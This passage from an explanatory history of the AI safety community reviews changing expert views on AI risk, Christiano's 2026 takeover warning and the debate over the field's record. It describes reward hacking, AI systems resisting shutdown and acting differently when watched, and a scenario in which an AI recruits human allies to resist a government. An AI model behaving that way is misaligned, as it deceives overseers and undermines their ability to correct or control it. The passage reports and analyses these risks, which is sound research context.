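Jamie Bernardi told McLean that people had expected an agent that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles. Instead, AI's abilities have come largely from data. If a current model seeks power, Bernardi suggested, it may have learned to do so from people rather than worked out that power helps with most goals. Alex Turner, who had proved the theorem about power and shutdown, disputed a different argument, which he attributed to Bostrom, that reinforcement learning trains an AI to care about reward itself,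 so a powerful one would seize control of its reward signal. Turner thought this might be true of some systems but did not follow from the use of reinforcement learning.

The basic worry still holds after these corrections, because it requires only that a system's goals differ from what its makers intended. Training can produce that result as easily as a badly written formula can. Russell, Steinhardt and Christiano had all expected machines to learn their goals, so not everyone in the community made the mistake. But the corrections do affect how likely the danger is. A model trained on human writing has little in common with a machine that has information only about paperclips, because it has already learned a great deal about what people want.

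Researchers may now be making a similar mistake about language models. Daniel Filan reminded McLean that, not long before, many people had expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, because it was the breakthrough people were excited about. Safety methods designed around today's models could become outdated just as quickly.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning. None of them spent the 2010s warning that AI might escape human control, but Hinton and Bengio began to do so in the spring of 2023.

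The *New York Times* reported on 1 May that Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had thought machines more intelligent than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer thought so. He was impressed that a language model could explain why a joke was funny. He had also come to think that digital networks might learn better than brains, because thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it by copying their connection strengths, whereas people have to explain things in words.

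By 2019 Bengio accepted that a few people should work on the problem, and ChatGPT made him think it was more urgent. He signed the letter calling for a pause in March 2023, and in July he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or centuries away, might arrive within two decades or even a few years. He told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI which explains and predicts things without acting on goals of its own. Such AI is quite close to the "tool" that Karnofsky recommended to the Singularity Institute in 2012.

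LeCun drew a different conclusion from the same language models. He thought they had learned to handle words without understanding the physical world or being able to plan, and in 2024 he said they were less intelligent than a house cat. He expected human-level AI to need new designs that engineers could build safeguards into. In late 2025 he left Meta (formerly Facebook) to start a company that would pursue such designs.

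Hinton and Bengio changed their minds mainly about when powerful AI would arrive, without any new proof that it would be dangerous. Their change of mind is therefore better evidence about the pace of AI than about whether people will be able to control it. Still, it matters that neither found another reason to dismiss the danger once they stopped believing it was distant. LeCun had always had another reason, his trust that engineers would correct mistakes, and faster progress did not undermine it.

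### Christiano's warning

Christiano had been one of the community's more hopeful members. In 2023 he put the total chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, while Yudkowsky thought catastrophe was close to certain. In November 2026, soon after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano gave the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems with their own goals would make the important decisions on Earth, and that a person would have as much chance of stopping them as of stopping the American military.

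He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year alone at about 10 per cent and said of the AI laboratories' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His reason was reward hacking. Training rewards models for getting high scores, and he feared that they were learning to manipulate the scoring instead of helping people. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that Hinton, who hosted the lectures, added that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

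Gibbs describes how Christiano thought an AI system might resist a government. It could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other. Ordinary citizens might not know whether the trouble came from AI or from a government or company abusing its power. This scenario is more political than the ones people described in 2010, and it doesn't require an all-powerful machine.

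Christiano's opinion deserves attention because he helped invent the training methods he was worried about. But it is one person's judgement about something that has never happened, and it is far from the typical expert forecast. Most of the experts surveyed that spring would have been surprised to see AI able to replace most professionals within three years, let alone take over. The press also made the warning sound more certain than it was. The subheading of Wells's article said that AI "will probably kill most of us", while the passage it quotes calls it "reasonably likely" that many people would die if a takeover happened.

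### The argument over the community's record

People who think the community was right can point out that its members took the possibility of powerful AI seriously when most computer scientists, companies and governments did not. They described specific problems, such as systems that would cheat on their objectives, resist being switched off and behave differently when watched, and researchers have since observed all three, at least in tests. The community also trained people, so when money and public interest arrived in the 2020s, experienced researchers were ready to teach newcomers. Christiano worked on MIRI's mathematics before he worked on learning from human preferences, so research that nobody uses may still have helped to produce methods that are now widely used.

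The opposite case is, first, that the community made few specific predictions. A prediction that AI will one day be very powerful is almost impossible to disprove if it has no date. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984) had already depicted machines that turned on people. When members made more specific claims, they were often wrong, as when Yudkowsky said in 2013 that neural networks had lost. The behaviours they predicted have appeared mainly in situations that researchers set up to look for them. Companies also had their own reasons to want reliable AI that followed instructions, so they might have done much of the useful research without encouragement.

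Some of the harshest judgements come from inside the field. Nine of the 17 people McLean interviewed thought the field had relied too heavily on long theoretical arguments. Gleave said that its record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic existed, although concern about safety had helped to inspire all three. Filan compared this to finding that people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. McLean chose people with a variety of opinions, so the numbers don't measure how common these views are. But none of the 17 seemed to want to discredit the field.

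The charge of luck is strongest against the theorists, who were right to expect rapid progress but wrong about how it would happen. It's weaker against people such as Christiano, who said in 2016 that ordinary neural networks might be enough and chose his research accordingly. The charge that the work had no effect is harder to settle, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Companies would probably have found some way to train models on human judgements, but they had less commercial reason to check whether a model would disable its own off switch.

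None of this shows that the community was right about the danger. Many experts now accept that AI will be enormously important but still expect it to turn out well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts thought on average that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, a slightly higher estimate than nine months earlier. Yet 57.5 per cent of them expected its effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 69.8 per cent of superforecasters and 42 per cent of the public. AI has not caused a catastrophe, which is what the sceptics would expect, but most of the community had predicted one only for systems more capable than any that yet exist.
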